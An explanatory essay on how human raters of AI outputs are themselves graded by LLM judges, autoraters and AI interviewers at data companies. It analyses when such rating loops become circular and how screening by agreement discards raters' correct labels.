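# Human raters of AI who are graded by AI

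## What is a rating loop, and when is it circular?

Companies that build large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) pay people to judge what the models write. In the most common task, a rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers then train the model to produce more of what raters prefer, and they compare versions of it by counting which one raters choose more often. The model writes new answers, and raters judge those as well. This cycle of output, rating and retraining is a rating loop.

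Raters make mistakes, so a grader checks their work. The grader may be a senior colleague, a short program or another LLM, and its verdict can affect whether a company accepts and pays for a rater's work. Problems arise when the rating loop is circular, meaning that the grader's standard for a good answer depends on the rated model (the one whose answers the rater judges), on a close relative of that model, or on the ratings the grader is supposed to check.

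### From one click to a trained model

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a user who writes that she feels tired and has trouble concentrating to show how much a rater has to decide. One answer recommends seeing a doctor, and another recommends relaxing and getting enough sleep. The rater prefers the first and marks this on a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

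The mark is then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) gives the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers usually record which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. The resulting record, called a preference label, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred this answer to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

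A large set of such labels trains a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two of these numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the doctor answer a score of 1.2 and the sleep answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the doctor answer is about 73%. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picked the doctor answer and 1.31 if she picked the sleep answer. A label that contradicts the current ranking adjusts the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly as one that confirms it (0.73 against 0.27). This helps when the rater has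 spotted a flaw, but does harm when she has clicked at random.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The rater's labels affect training through these scores, so no rater needs to see the answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the labeled pairs. According to Lambert, the reward model usually starts as a copy of the same instruction-tuned model it will help train. Developers also want labels on answers from the current family of models, so the next answers a rater sees tend to come from a model already shaped by earlier labels.

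Developers can also use the same clicks to measure progress, by having raters compare answers from two versions of a model and calculating the share of comparisons each version wins. They use human labels to train and test LLM judges too, which are LLMs prompted or trained to evaluate text. A typical judge receives instructions, a question and two answers, much as a rater would. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists all of these uses of human labels, along with data for fine-tuning. If the labels are consistently biased, training and evaluation can go wrong in the same way, and the evaluation will then miss the errors from training.

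### Why raters need grading

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain bad labels without assuming that raters mean harm. Raters get exhausted or lack the expertise an item needs, and some will answer at random to save effort if nobody monitors them. In the paper's model, a rater's label follows the population's preferences when she pays attention to an item, and she flips a coin when she doesn't. If 80% of people would choose the doctor answer, a rater who pays attention to 70% of her items will choose it 71% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). The gap between 80% and 71% is too small to detect in a handful of labels, but the noise adds up. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

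The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the rater's culture, the wording of the instructions and the interface design to the list of influences. It also warns that labels can drift over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against this.

Honest disagreement is harder to deal with because there is no mistake to correct. For the tired user, Buyl and colleagues name three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. All three are reasonable, and raters who rank them differently will choose different answers. A grader who marks one of those raters down is enforcing a ranking of the principles rather than catching an error.

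Finally, some labels express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer given only because the question demands one. Repeating an item weeks later, or rewording it, can expose such answers. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while she measures something other than what the developer wanted. The choice of whom to drop also affects the results, since removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

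### Gold items, agreement and kappa

A gold item is a task with a trusted answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to test the rater. *Users as Annotators* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both list such tasks among the established checks and add that preference data often have no true answer.

Researchers therefore tend to choose gold-standard questions from the easy cases. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) needed people to tag quotations from community conversations in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Fifteen people first tagged 19 quotations independently. The researchers then used four questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed to test basic understanding. Questions like these catch raters who aren't reading, but they reveal little about raters' judgement on the quotations where the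 fifteen disagreed.

The other standard check gives the same item to two raters and counts how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when one answer dominates, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave their usual mix of verdicts at random. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as acceptable or not. Both accept 80, both reject 5, only the first accepts another 5, and only the second accepts another 10. They agree on 85, so p_o is 0.85. The first accepted 85 answers in total and the second 90, so p_e = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78. Kappa is then 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater had accepted exactly half of the answers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

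Real ratings show the same gap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries on seven-point scales. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31. The researchers attribute the low values to lopsided scores, since most raters rarely used the bottom of the scale.

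Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that comes from shared mistakes. If two judges accept the same fluent but false statement, they agree, and kappa goes up.

### Five places where a machine can enter

A program may select raters before any labeling begins by scoring applicants' tests or profiles. Its influence is hard to trace afterwards because the applicants it rejected produced no labels.

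AI can also advise raters before they submit their labels. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 people, who produced over 7,000 annotations. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people tagged each quotation, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they raised people's confidence, and people adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Using the assisted labels to evaluate LLMs also significantly raised the reported scores. The failure rate on the understanding questions was 11.6% overall and did not change significantly, so a grader who relied on those questions would not have noticed the suggestions' effect.

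A machine can screen the label afterwards, and someone then keeps, returns or discards it based on the result. Liu and colleagues list both expert and AI monitoring as methods of quality control.

An AI model can produce the label itself, either because a rater hands the task to a chatbot or because the developer uses a model to save money. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites evidence that crowd workers use chatbots to write summaries, and explains that this is harder to detect in rating work because a bare "A" or "B" has no writing style to analyse. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a model's label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic labels are biased but not very noisy.

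Finally, a machine can learn from raters' labels. Reward models and many LLM judges are trained this way, and developers also use reward models to filter data. If a model trained on last month's labels screens this month's, the old labels become the standard for the new ones.

### Layered checks and circular loops

Whether any of these five positions is circular depends on where the machine's standard comes from. A simple test is to imagine that the rated model gets something wrong. If the grader's standard would be wrong for the same reason, the loop is circular. If the standard comes from elsewhere, the check is layered, meaning that the second look has a real chance of catching what the first one missed.

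A check can be layered even when a machine carries it out from start to finish. For example, the rated model cites a web page, the rater reports that the link is dead, and a program requests the page and reads the server's reply. The program can make mistakes, such as when a website blocks automated visitors, and these may unfairly lower the rater's grade. But they don't depend on the rated model's judgment of the page. The check is independent but narrow, since a working link does not show that the page supports the claim.

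A rating loop is circular in the plainest sense when the model being rated also grades its raters. Suppose the model recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine and a rater marks the answer as wrong. If the same model then checks her verdict, it is likely to rely on the same mistaken information and record her correction as an error. The loop can still catch someone who clicks at random, because random answers will often conflict with any sensible standard. But it cannot provide evidence that the model is good, since high agreement may only mean that screening has removed the raters who disagreed.

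Some research on LLM judges supports this worry. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models from four developers on 620 real questions from clinicians, and compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from outside judges. Across 13,760 judgements, models favoured their own answers in both specialist questions and simulated consultations, with or without a written scoring guide. Revealing who wrote each answer weakened the effect only modestly. These judges ranked answers and did not grade people, so applying the finding to human raters is an inference, though a small one.

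A judge closely related to the model it rates raises the same problem, but less visibly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour their "student" models, which developers trained on data from the judge, and that this bias is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that agreement between a judge and a related model is not automatically independent verification. A reward model that began as a copy of the rated model is also a close relative.

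An LLM judge from an unrelated family, built by another company on another base model, is not circular by the definition above, because its standard does not derive from the rated model. But it may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if their errors had been random. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, but outsiders may lack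 the information to tell whether models are related.

Answering exam questions is quite different from rating, but newer studies of judges have similar findings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of machine judge.

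The unrelated judge is therefore a layered check, but a weaker one than its separate origin suggests. If it shares the rated model's mistake, a rater who is right will disagree with two models that agree with each other, and their agreement doesn't show which side is wrong. How often this happens has to be measured. Hossain and colleagues propose a small set of trusted examples, which can show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. For this to work, the trusted answers have to be an outside check, meaning evidence that does not come from any model or label inside the loop.

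## Where do machines grade the people who rate AI?

Data companies recruit raters, run the software they work in and sell the resulting labels to AI developers. Several now use LLMs to check raters' work, and some also use them to decide whom to hire. Most public information about this comes from the companies' own blogs and help pages, so the accuracy figures are self-reported. A company that sells a grader has little reason to publish low ones.

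### OpenAI's researchers as graders

Companies graded raters before LLMs could do it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, one of its first models to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the contractors were chosen. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several model answers to the same prompt and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI's researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the writing out of seven. They also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of six.

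A careful candidate could miss the cutoff simply by preferring different answers. The cutoff was high, given that OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons between summaries in an earlier project. The chosen raters also agreed with one another less often (72.6% of the time) than a separate group that OpenAI hired without the test (77.3%).

The earlier project, which OpenAI describes in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives some reason to doubt that removing raters helps much. Raters there matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not help, but taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The researchers believed much of the noise came from difficult, subjective comparisons. Even so, the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists raters'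 agreement with experts and with one another as standard screening criteria.

OpenAI's researchers set the standard and could notice the model's mistakes, so the arrangement wasn't circular. But it judged raters by how closely they matched the researchers' preferences. A company that replaces the researchers with an LLM needs another source for its standard.

### Scale AI's debating models

Scale AI uses LLM graders, which it calls autoraters, on some of its hardest work, in which experts write solutions to PhD-level problems. Customers use these solutions to train models to reason. The autoraters grade whether each solution and its reasoning are correct, but they do not grade preferences.

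Before Scale added the autorater, one expert solved each problem and another solved it again without seeing the first solution. They discussed any differences, and a human reviewer made a final check. Scale put the autorater just before that final check. In the autorater, two LLMs solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert, they debate over several rounds before a third LLM decides whether the expert's solution is correct.

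Scale tested the method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, two public collections of expert-level problems with reference answers, and Scale used LLMs to write plausible wrong answers to them. Scale also used more than 500 of its own problems with contributors' real answers, which its human reviewers had marked right or wrong. In what Scale calls its most advanced dataset, a single LLM caught 23% of the wrong answers and the debate caught 82%. The debate also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by 29 percentage points on average. On live projects, the share of items that the final human reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%.

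Scale considers the extra false alarms an acceptable tradeoff. They would be a bigger problem in live work than in the test, though, because most live answers are correct. Suppose experts submit 1,000 answers and 90 are wrong, matching the 9% that reviewers used to flag. At the test's rates, the autorater would catch 74 of the 90. It would also flag at least 264 of the 910 correct answers, or 29%, which is a minimum because Scale gives only the rise in false alarms. Nearly four out of five flags would then be on correct answers. The real proportion may be smaller, since 29 points is an average over several test sets. The fall from 9% to 1% can't be used to estimate it, because that figure counts errors that got through, not correct answers that the autorater held back.

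Scale says a second expert may fix a bad answer, or the company may discard it. It does not mention any effect on the contributor's pay or later work.

The company also turned the debate into a live assistant. While an expert is still working, the LLMs check the draft, and another LLM summarises possible mistakes and suggests how to proceed without giving the correct answer. About 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of those (roughly 13% of all contributors) changed a wrong answer to the right one. Scale doesn't report how many people gave up a right answer because of the assistant. The assistant also makes the later check less independent, because an expert who has followed the debate's hints is more likely to pass another debate between the same models, whether or not the hints were good.

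Live problems have no answer key, so the autorater grades against whatever answer its LLMs work out. Scale ran its tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters and OpenAI's o3 as judge, and again with smaller open models from Mistral, Qwen, and Llama. In its own operations, Scale runs open models on its own servers to keep customers' data confidential, but it doesn't name the models. If a customer trains a descendant of Qwen on solutions that a Qwen model has approved, the check is circular. Even if the customer's model is unrelated, it may share errors with the models that check the solutions, a risk that Kim and colleagues measured. The final human reviewer can still catch a mistake that all the models share, unless she makes it too.

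### Toloka's agents and Meta's Llama judge

Toloka, another data company, grades mainly against written rules. Its *LLM QA* runs on every submission and starts a separate LLM agent for each quality criterion, because an agent that judges several criteria at once tends to give vague, averaged verdicts. Each agent receives the task, the guidelines and the item to check. It can open web pages, view images, process audio and run code. It returns "pass", "fail" or "unable to verify". Toloka included the last verdict because a model that cannot express uncertainty will guess. It covers technical obstacles, such as a broken link, and guidelines that are open to interpretation.

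After the check, the rater gets questions that point to the problem without naming the error. Toloka hopes people will learn more by finding the error themselves. Only developers see the agent's full reasoning, which makes it harder for a rater to tell a real mistake from a wrong verdict. Toloka says wrongly failed work goes to human review, but does not say whether a fail affects pay.

Toloka tested the system on more than 300 real submissions from over 20 live projects. It favoured hard cases, including ones on which human reviewers would typically disagree, and its senior quality reviewers set the correct verdicts. The agents' fail verdicts were right 75.6% of the time, and their pass verdicts 92.2% of the time. They caught 79.5% of the submissions that deserved to fail. Toloka accepts the higher error rate on fail verdicts because it considers passing a bad submission worse than giving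 a good one a second look.

"Wrong" here means that Toloka's own senior staff disagreed with the agent, on items chosen partly because people disagree about them, so some of those rejections may have been defensible. The figure for ordinary work is also hard to predict. Ordinary submissions are easier to judge, which should reduce false alarms. But if fewer of them are bad, false alarms will make up a larger share of the rejections, as in the Scale example.

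Whether Toloka's check is circular depends on the criterion. An agent that opens a product page and compares it with a rater's description has evidence independent of its own judgment. For a criterion such as sound reasoning, the agent has to rely on its own abilities, and Toloka doesn't name the model behind it. Customers set the rules, and Toloka advises them to settle the quality criteria before writing guidelines that support them. This makes grading more consistent, but it also means that a rater who departs from a bad rule for a good reason will probably fail.

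At Meta, the grader came from the same family as the model in training. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe how annotators from an outside company wrote questions and answers about images, which Meta used to help fine-tune a version of Llama 3 that can process images. The researchers then tested Llama 3 70B as a judge of those answers. It grades each criterion separately as "good", "minimum" or "insufficient", and the software combines the grades into a score:

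score = Σ weight × (grade / highest possible grade)

In the paper's example, an answer gets 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 out of 5 for truthfulness and 5 out of 5 for harmlessness, with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%. Its weighted score is 18% + 12% + 40% = 70%. The researchers running the project set a passing threshold. An answer that scores below it is marked "REDO", goes back to the annotator and stays out of the training data. If the threshold were 70%, this answer would pass despite its poor grade for truthfulness.

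Seventeen researchers reviewed 397 answers together with the judge's feedback and marked whether they agreed with its grades. They agreed with all four grades on 79.55% of the answers. The grades covered comprehensiveness, grammar and presentation, following instructions, and tone, but not accuracy, which Meta's guidelines included. The comparison was generous because the researchers saw the judge's feedback before giving their own views. Most answers also received "good" on every criterion, and lopsided grades make high agreement easy to reach, as with the news summaries in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study.

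Llama's influence on the annotators caused problems with accuracy. In a separate experiment, some annotators could ask a Llama 3 model for a draft before writing their own answers. On questions about what was happening in an image, auditors found the unassisted answer more honest in 46.7% of comparisons and the assisted one in 13.3%. Wang and colleagues explain that annotators had copied details the model had made up. If Llama then judges such answers and the approved ones train the next Llama, the process is circular. It was not a closed loop, because Meta's researchers wrote the grading rules and people also audited the work, but a mistake shared by the drafting model and the judge could easily enter the training data.

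### Labelbox and the grading of preferences

Labelbox comes closest among companies to describing machine grading of preferences. It sells labeling software and supplies raters through a network called Alignerr. Its AutoQA feature uses an LLM to score labels and explain the scores. In an example from Labelbox, a customer sends everything that scores below 4 to a separate queue for further review. Customers can also tell raters to "incorporate the feedback from the LLM". Labelbox gives no accuracy figures for AutoQA.

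Labelbox calls this kind of check an *AI critic*. According to its documentation, the customer sets the standard by writing instructions with examples of good and bad answers. The LLM then returns a score from 0 to 5, with a reason and suggested improvements. Only the customer's workspace administrator can see this feedback. Low-scoring work can then go to team members for review or rework.

One sample instruction concerns a user who asks why she is always tired. The low-quality example attributes her tiredness to habits such as poor sleep and diet. The high-quality one expresses sympathy, mentions medical conditions and recommends a healthcare provider. Buyl and colleagues' example involves almost the same choice, but here the customer has already made it, and the LLM enforces it.

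Labelbox lists human preference tasks among the work its LLM critic can evaluate. However, the sample program grades an answer that a person wrote, and does not show how the LLM would grade a choice between two answers. The LLM could check the rater's written explanation, look for a violation of the instructions, or choose an answer itself and compare its choice with the rater's. The last method would treat disagreement with the LLM as an error. The documentation does not rule out this method or confirm that anyone uses it.

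In a newer version of the tool, Labelbox lets each project choose the model that powers the critic. Whether the loop is circular can depend on that choice, and the raters may not know which model is grading them. In the support article *Failed to get AI Critic response*, Arya tells raters who see an error message about the critic in their editor that it concerns an internal feature and that they can ignore it.

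A low score may also count against a rater when she seeks her next job. Labelbox recommends adding AutoQA to review workflows that can send work back to Alignerr raters. Customers choosing raters on Labelbox's *Alignerr Connect* can see each person's rework rate, efficiency and assessment scores. Labelbox does not explain whether work returned because of an LLM's verdict counts towards the rework rate. If it does, a rater who often disagrees with the LLM will look careless to customers.

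Other vendors offer similar tools. SuperAnnotate's *From Self-QA to LLMs* gives customers sample code for three kinds of check. In one, an annotator clicks a button and an LLM tells her whether her caption passes, why, and what to fix. In another, GPT-4 scores answers for grammar, relevance and politeness, and the customer filters out the low-scoring ones without giving reasons. In the third, a reward model from Nvidia scores the answers.

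A much simpler check in the same guide divides the number of distinct three-word sequences in an answer by the total number of such sequences. An answer with 90 distinct sequences out of 100 has a diversity score of 0.90. Customers can then filter annotators by their average score. The check does not involve any rated model, so it is not circular, but it penalises annotators who repeat a technical term because it is the right one.

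HumanSignal, which makes labeling software, scores annotators on how well they match one another, a trusted set of answers and a model's predictions. It presents the comparison with the model as a way to catch "drift and bias". That can work when the model is reliable and independent. But if the predictions come from the model that the labels are meant to improve, the annotators who find its mistakes will get the lowest scores. The separate score against trusted answers can reveal this, but only for the kinds of mistake that those answers cover.

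### Interviews with an AI

Machines grade some people before they have rated anything. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI projects, requires an interview with an AI that asks questions about the role, transcribes the replies and evaluates them. Mercor's *AI Interview* calls this the "standard and only method" of screening candidates. The interview usually takes about 20 minutes. Candidates can retake it up to three times, and the result carries over to any other application that needs the same interview. They cannot get a recording or a transcript, and they may not use LLMs to compose their replies, rate model answers or explain their ratings.

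At Labelbox, an AI called Zara interviews applicants in several languages and adapts the interviews to their experience. Mercor's candidates can't read transcripts, but Labelbox's customers can when they select raters. The company says it accepts 3% of applicants after a mix of human and AI interviews. According to Arya, in *Alignerr Interview FAQs*, the AI interview is a preliminary check and is compulsory for applicants who see it on their dashboard. The answer about how applicants learn whether they passed covers only those who did. OpenTrain, a marketplace for AI trainers, automates more of the customer's side. In *AI Interviews For Every Applicant* (2025), it promises a ranked shortlist with interview scores so that customers can skip the first round of screening.

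Mercor argues that its interview makes evaluation consistent and fair. Consistency is plausible because one system interviews everyone, but the company's help page gives no figures on whether people with high scores become better raters. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that AI interviewers on such platforms also assess pace, enunciation and filler words. Someone can speak hesitantly and still be good at spotting a false claim. Bianet also cites Reddit comments from applicants with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got hired. The comments show frustration, but not how often the interviews go wrong. The article also covers workers' fears that one poorly rated task could end their contract, and the lawsuits against several of these companies.

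An AI interviewer can bias a model's ratings by affecting who is hired to rate it. If the interviewer is related to that model, it may give higher scores to applicants who reason and express themselves as the model does. This isn't circular in the same way as an AI check on a rating, because the applicant has not yet judged the model. The companies do not name the models that conduct their interviews or say who set the reference scores, so outsiders can't test for this bias.

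### What the companies have not published

The largest gap in the public evidence concerns preference labels, which record a rater's choice of A over B. It's unclear whether machine grading of these choices is routine or rare. Scale's and Toloka's figures cover correct solutions and written quality criteria, and Meta's cover the style and completeness of written answers. None of these companies has published a comparable figure for preference labels alone. Labelbox supports preference tasks but hasn't reported how many customers use the critic for them. Verdantix's *Toloka data labeling platform*, a directory entry, lists both preference labeling and always-on LLM quality checks among Toloka's services. It's unclear from the entry whether the checks apply to the preferences themselves or only to explanations and formatting.

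The companies also disclose little about how machine grades affect raters. They describe queues, rework and discarded data, but rarely connect a particular machine verdict to a payment or a dismissal. They also say little about which model grades which project, so a developer who buys labels can't tell whether the grading is circular. A data company could fill most of these gaps by recording, for every batch, which model screened it, which labels the model rejected and what a human reviewer thought of a random sample of the rejections.

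## What does a rating still tell us after a machine has screened it?

Data companies rarely publish the labels their graders reject, so an invented example is the easiest way to show what screening does. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one better answer, and picks the better one 750 times. A machine grader judges the same pairs and picks the better answer 800 times. Their errors are independent, so the rater is right 75% of the time whether or not the machine is. The company keeps the rater's label only if the machine picked the same answer.

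The rater and the machine are both right on 600 pairs (0.75 × 0.80 × 1,000) and both wrong on 50 (0.25 × 0.20 × 1,000). With only two options, two wrong judges always agree, so the company keeps 650 labels. Of these, 92.3% are right, which is better than either judge alone, and a developer with plenty of data may be happy to discard the other 350 pairs.

Screening is most harmful on the 200 pairs that the machine got wrong. The rater was right on 150 of them, and the company discards all 150. It keeps the other 50, where she made the same mistake as the machine, so every remaining label on these pairs is wrong. This may not matter much if the machine's errors are random. But if it has a consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers, the screened data contain no label that corrects it.

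### When the rater copies the machine

Now suppose the rater copies the machine's choice on a random half of the pairs. On those 500, she always agrees with it and is right 400 times. On the other 500, they agree 325 times, and 300 of those shared choices are right. The company now keeps 825 labels, of which 700, or 84.8%, are right. Agreement rises from 65% to 82.5%, but the accuracy of the kept labels falls by more than seven percentage points. On the machine's 200 mistakes, the rater now gives 75 correct labels instead of 150.

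If the rater copied the machine, a quality score based on agreement would rise. Her accuracy on gold items would also rise, from 75% to 77.5%, if they resembled the other pairs, because the machine is slightly more accurate than she is. Nobody could prove from these numbers that she copied, because an honest rater who shared many of the machine's mistakes could produce the same results.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, model copying in a similar way, with workers reporting their own judgement on some items and an LLM's answer on others. They also make the example's independence assumption, that a worker's careful judgement and the LLM's answer are related only through the truth. Where people and machines make the same errors, the 92.3% overstates the strength of agreement as evidence.

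### What the rating adds to the machine's label

Neither agreement nor accuracy measures how much the rater's label reveals to someone who already has the machine's label. Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional mutual information. If Y is the right answer, H the rater's label and M the machine's label, the formula is:

I(Y; H | M) = Σ p(y, h, m) × log₂ [p(y | h, m) / p(y | m)]

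The sum covers every combination of right answer, rater's label and machine's label. The fraction compares the probability of the right answer given both labels with its probability given the machine's label alone. If the rater's label never changes that probability, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm equals 0, and the rating adds no information beyond the machine's label. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

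In the example, the machine's choice is right 80% of the time. That rises to 92.3% when the rater agrees with it and falls to 57.1% (200 of 350) when she disagrees. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, and neither the machine nor the rater favours one position, her label adds about 0.12 bits of information per pair. Once she copies the machine half the time, her label adds only 0.04 bits, about two-thirds less, even though her agreement with the machine and her accuracy have both gone up.

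Among the kept labels, the figure is zero, with or without copying. Every kept label matches the machine's, so anyone who knows M already knows H, and the company could replace the rater's column with the machine's without changing the file. The rater now contributes only by affecting which pairs are kept. This still helps, because the machine is right on 80% of all pairs but on 92.3% of those where she agreed.

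The company can preserve the rest of her contribution by keeping the rejected pairs, which contain her 150 corrections. Because each pair has only two options, the company can reconstruct every label she gave from the machine's labels and a list of the pairs where she disagreed.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

When the rater and the machine disagree, a company can delete the rater's label, replace it with the machine's, return the pair to the rater, or ask a third judge. The table applies each rule to the original example, before any copying. It assumes that a rater who gets a pair back switches to the machine's label half the time, at random, and that the third judge is right 80% of the time, with independent errors.

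| Rule | Labels left | Labels that are right | Correct labels on the machine's 200 mistakes | Agreement with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 150 | 65% |
| Delete | 650 | 600 (92.3%) | 0 | 100% |
| Overwrite | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 0 | 100% |
| Return to the rater | 1,000 | 775 (77.5%) | 75 | 82.5% |
| Ask a third judge | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 120 | 84% |

If the company overwrites the rater's label whenever the machine disagrees, it ends up with the machine's labels on all 1,000 pairs, which it could have had without hiring her. Neither the labels nor the choice of pairs then carries any information from her. Accuracy still improves, because the machine fixes 200 of her mistakes and spoils 150 of her correct labels. A machine less accurate than the rater would lower accuracy.

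In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 640 items from four datasets with labels for whether a text was factually consistent with its source. A group of four LLMs labeled the items again, and its labels differed from between 17.5% and 39.4% of the originals, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing either label. They found that the original labels were wrong on 6.2% to 21.2% of all items.

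Dividing the errors by the disagreements gives the share of disputes in which the experts sided with the LLMs, which was about 62% in a dialogue dataset but only 28% in a paraphrasing dataset. In three of the four datasets, the experts upheld the original label in most disputes, so overwriting every disputed label would have made those datasets worse. The LLMs' confidence helped identify which labels were wrong. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

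Returning a pair helps only if the rater reconsiders it on its merits. If she corrects half of her 200 mistakes and keeps all 150 of her correct labels, 850 labels will be right. If she switches to the machine's label at random half the time, the result is the same as if she had copied the machine from the start, and if she always switches, it is the same as overwriting her labels.

The two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study discussed the cases on which they differed, which is similar to returning an item. Their agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, and kappa from 0.486 to 0.851. But they were colleagues who could persuade each other, and neither controlled the other's pay.

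A third judge preserves most of the rater's corrections in the table because its errors are independent. If it were a copy of the first machine, the result would again match overwriting. Even a perfect third judge would miss the 50 pairs that the rater and the machine both got wrong, because it would never receive them.

This also distorts any accuracy figure based on the corrected labels. Suppose a perfect expert resolves all 350 disagreements and the company treats the resulting labels as correct. The machine appears right on 850 pairs and the rater on 800. This overstates the accuracy of both by five percentage points, because the 50 mistakes they share count as correct.

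Medical researchers know this problem from discrepant analysis, in which a third test resolves only the cases where a new test and an established one disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the method usually makes the new test look better than it is. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes it as typically not recommended.

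*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a new test for respiratory infections, shows a more cautious way to use a third opinion. In the 86 disagreements between the new test and an established one, a third test matched the new one 55 times and the established one 31 times. The researchers reported those figures but didn't change any results, because the third test had limitations of its own and had covered only the disputed samples.

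Nahum and colleagues treated undisputed labels as correct without checking them. By this standard, the LLM group's accuracy could only rise or stay the same. The measured accuracy of GPT-4, one of the four models, rose from 73% to 83%. Some of that rise is probably real, since the experts judged the disputed items blind. But any mistake that GPT-4 shared with the original labels still counts as a correct answer.

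### Filtering real preference data

Most researchers test a filter by training a model on the labels that remain and checking whether it improves. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets, which included human and machine labels. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. GPT-4o compared the resulting models on 200 prompts, and a reward model not used in the cleaning scored their answers.

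Deleting suspect labels generally worked better than flipping them. The most consistent method was to delete a label when more than half of a committee of six reward models disagreed with it. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, this raised the average reward score from 6.51 to 6.83, whereas deleting the labels that GPT-4o alone rejected lowered it to 5.66. The gap between deleting and flipping was larger on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where deleting the labels that the committee rejected raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48 and flipping them lowered it to 3.18.

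Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 items that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, and swapping "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't make either answer good. Another method ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. On two of the four datasets, this method had the highest share of wins and ties against the model trained on uncleaned data. Some of the benefit of filtering by agreement may therefore come from dropping bad prompts rather than bad ratings.

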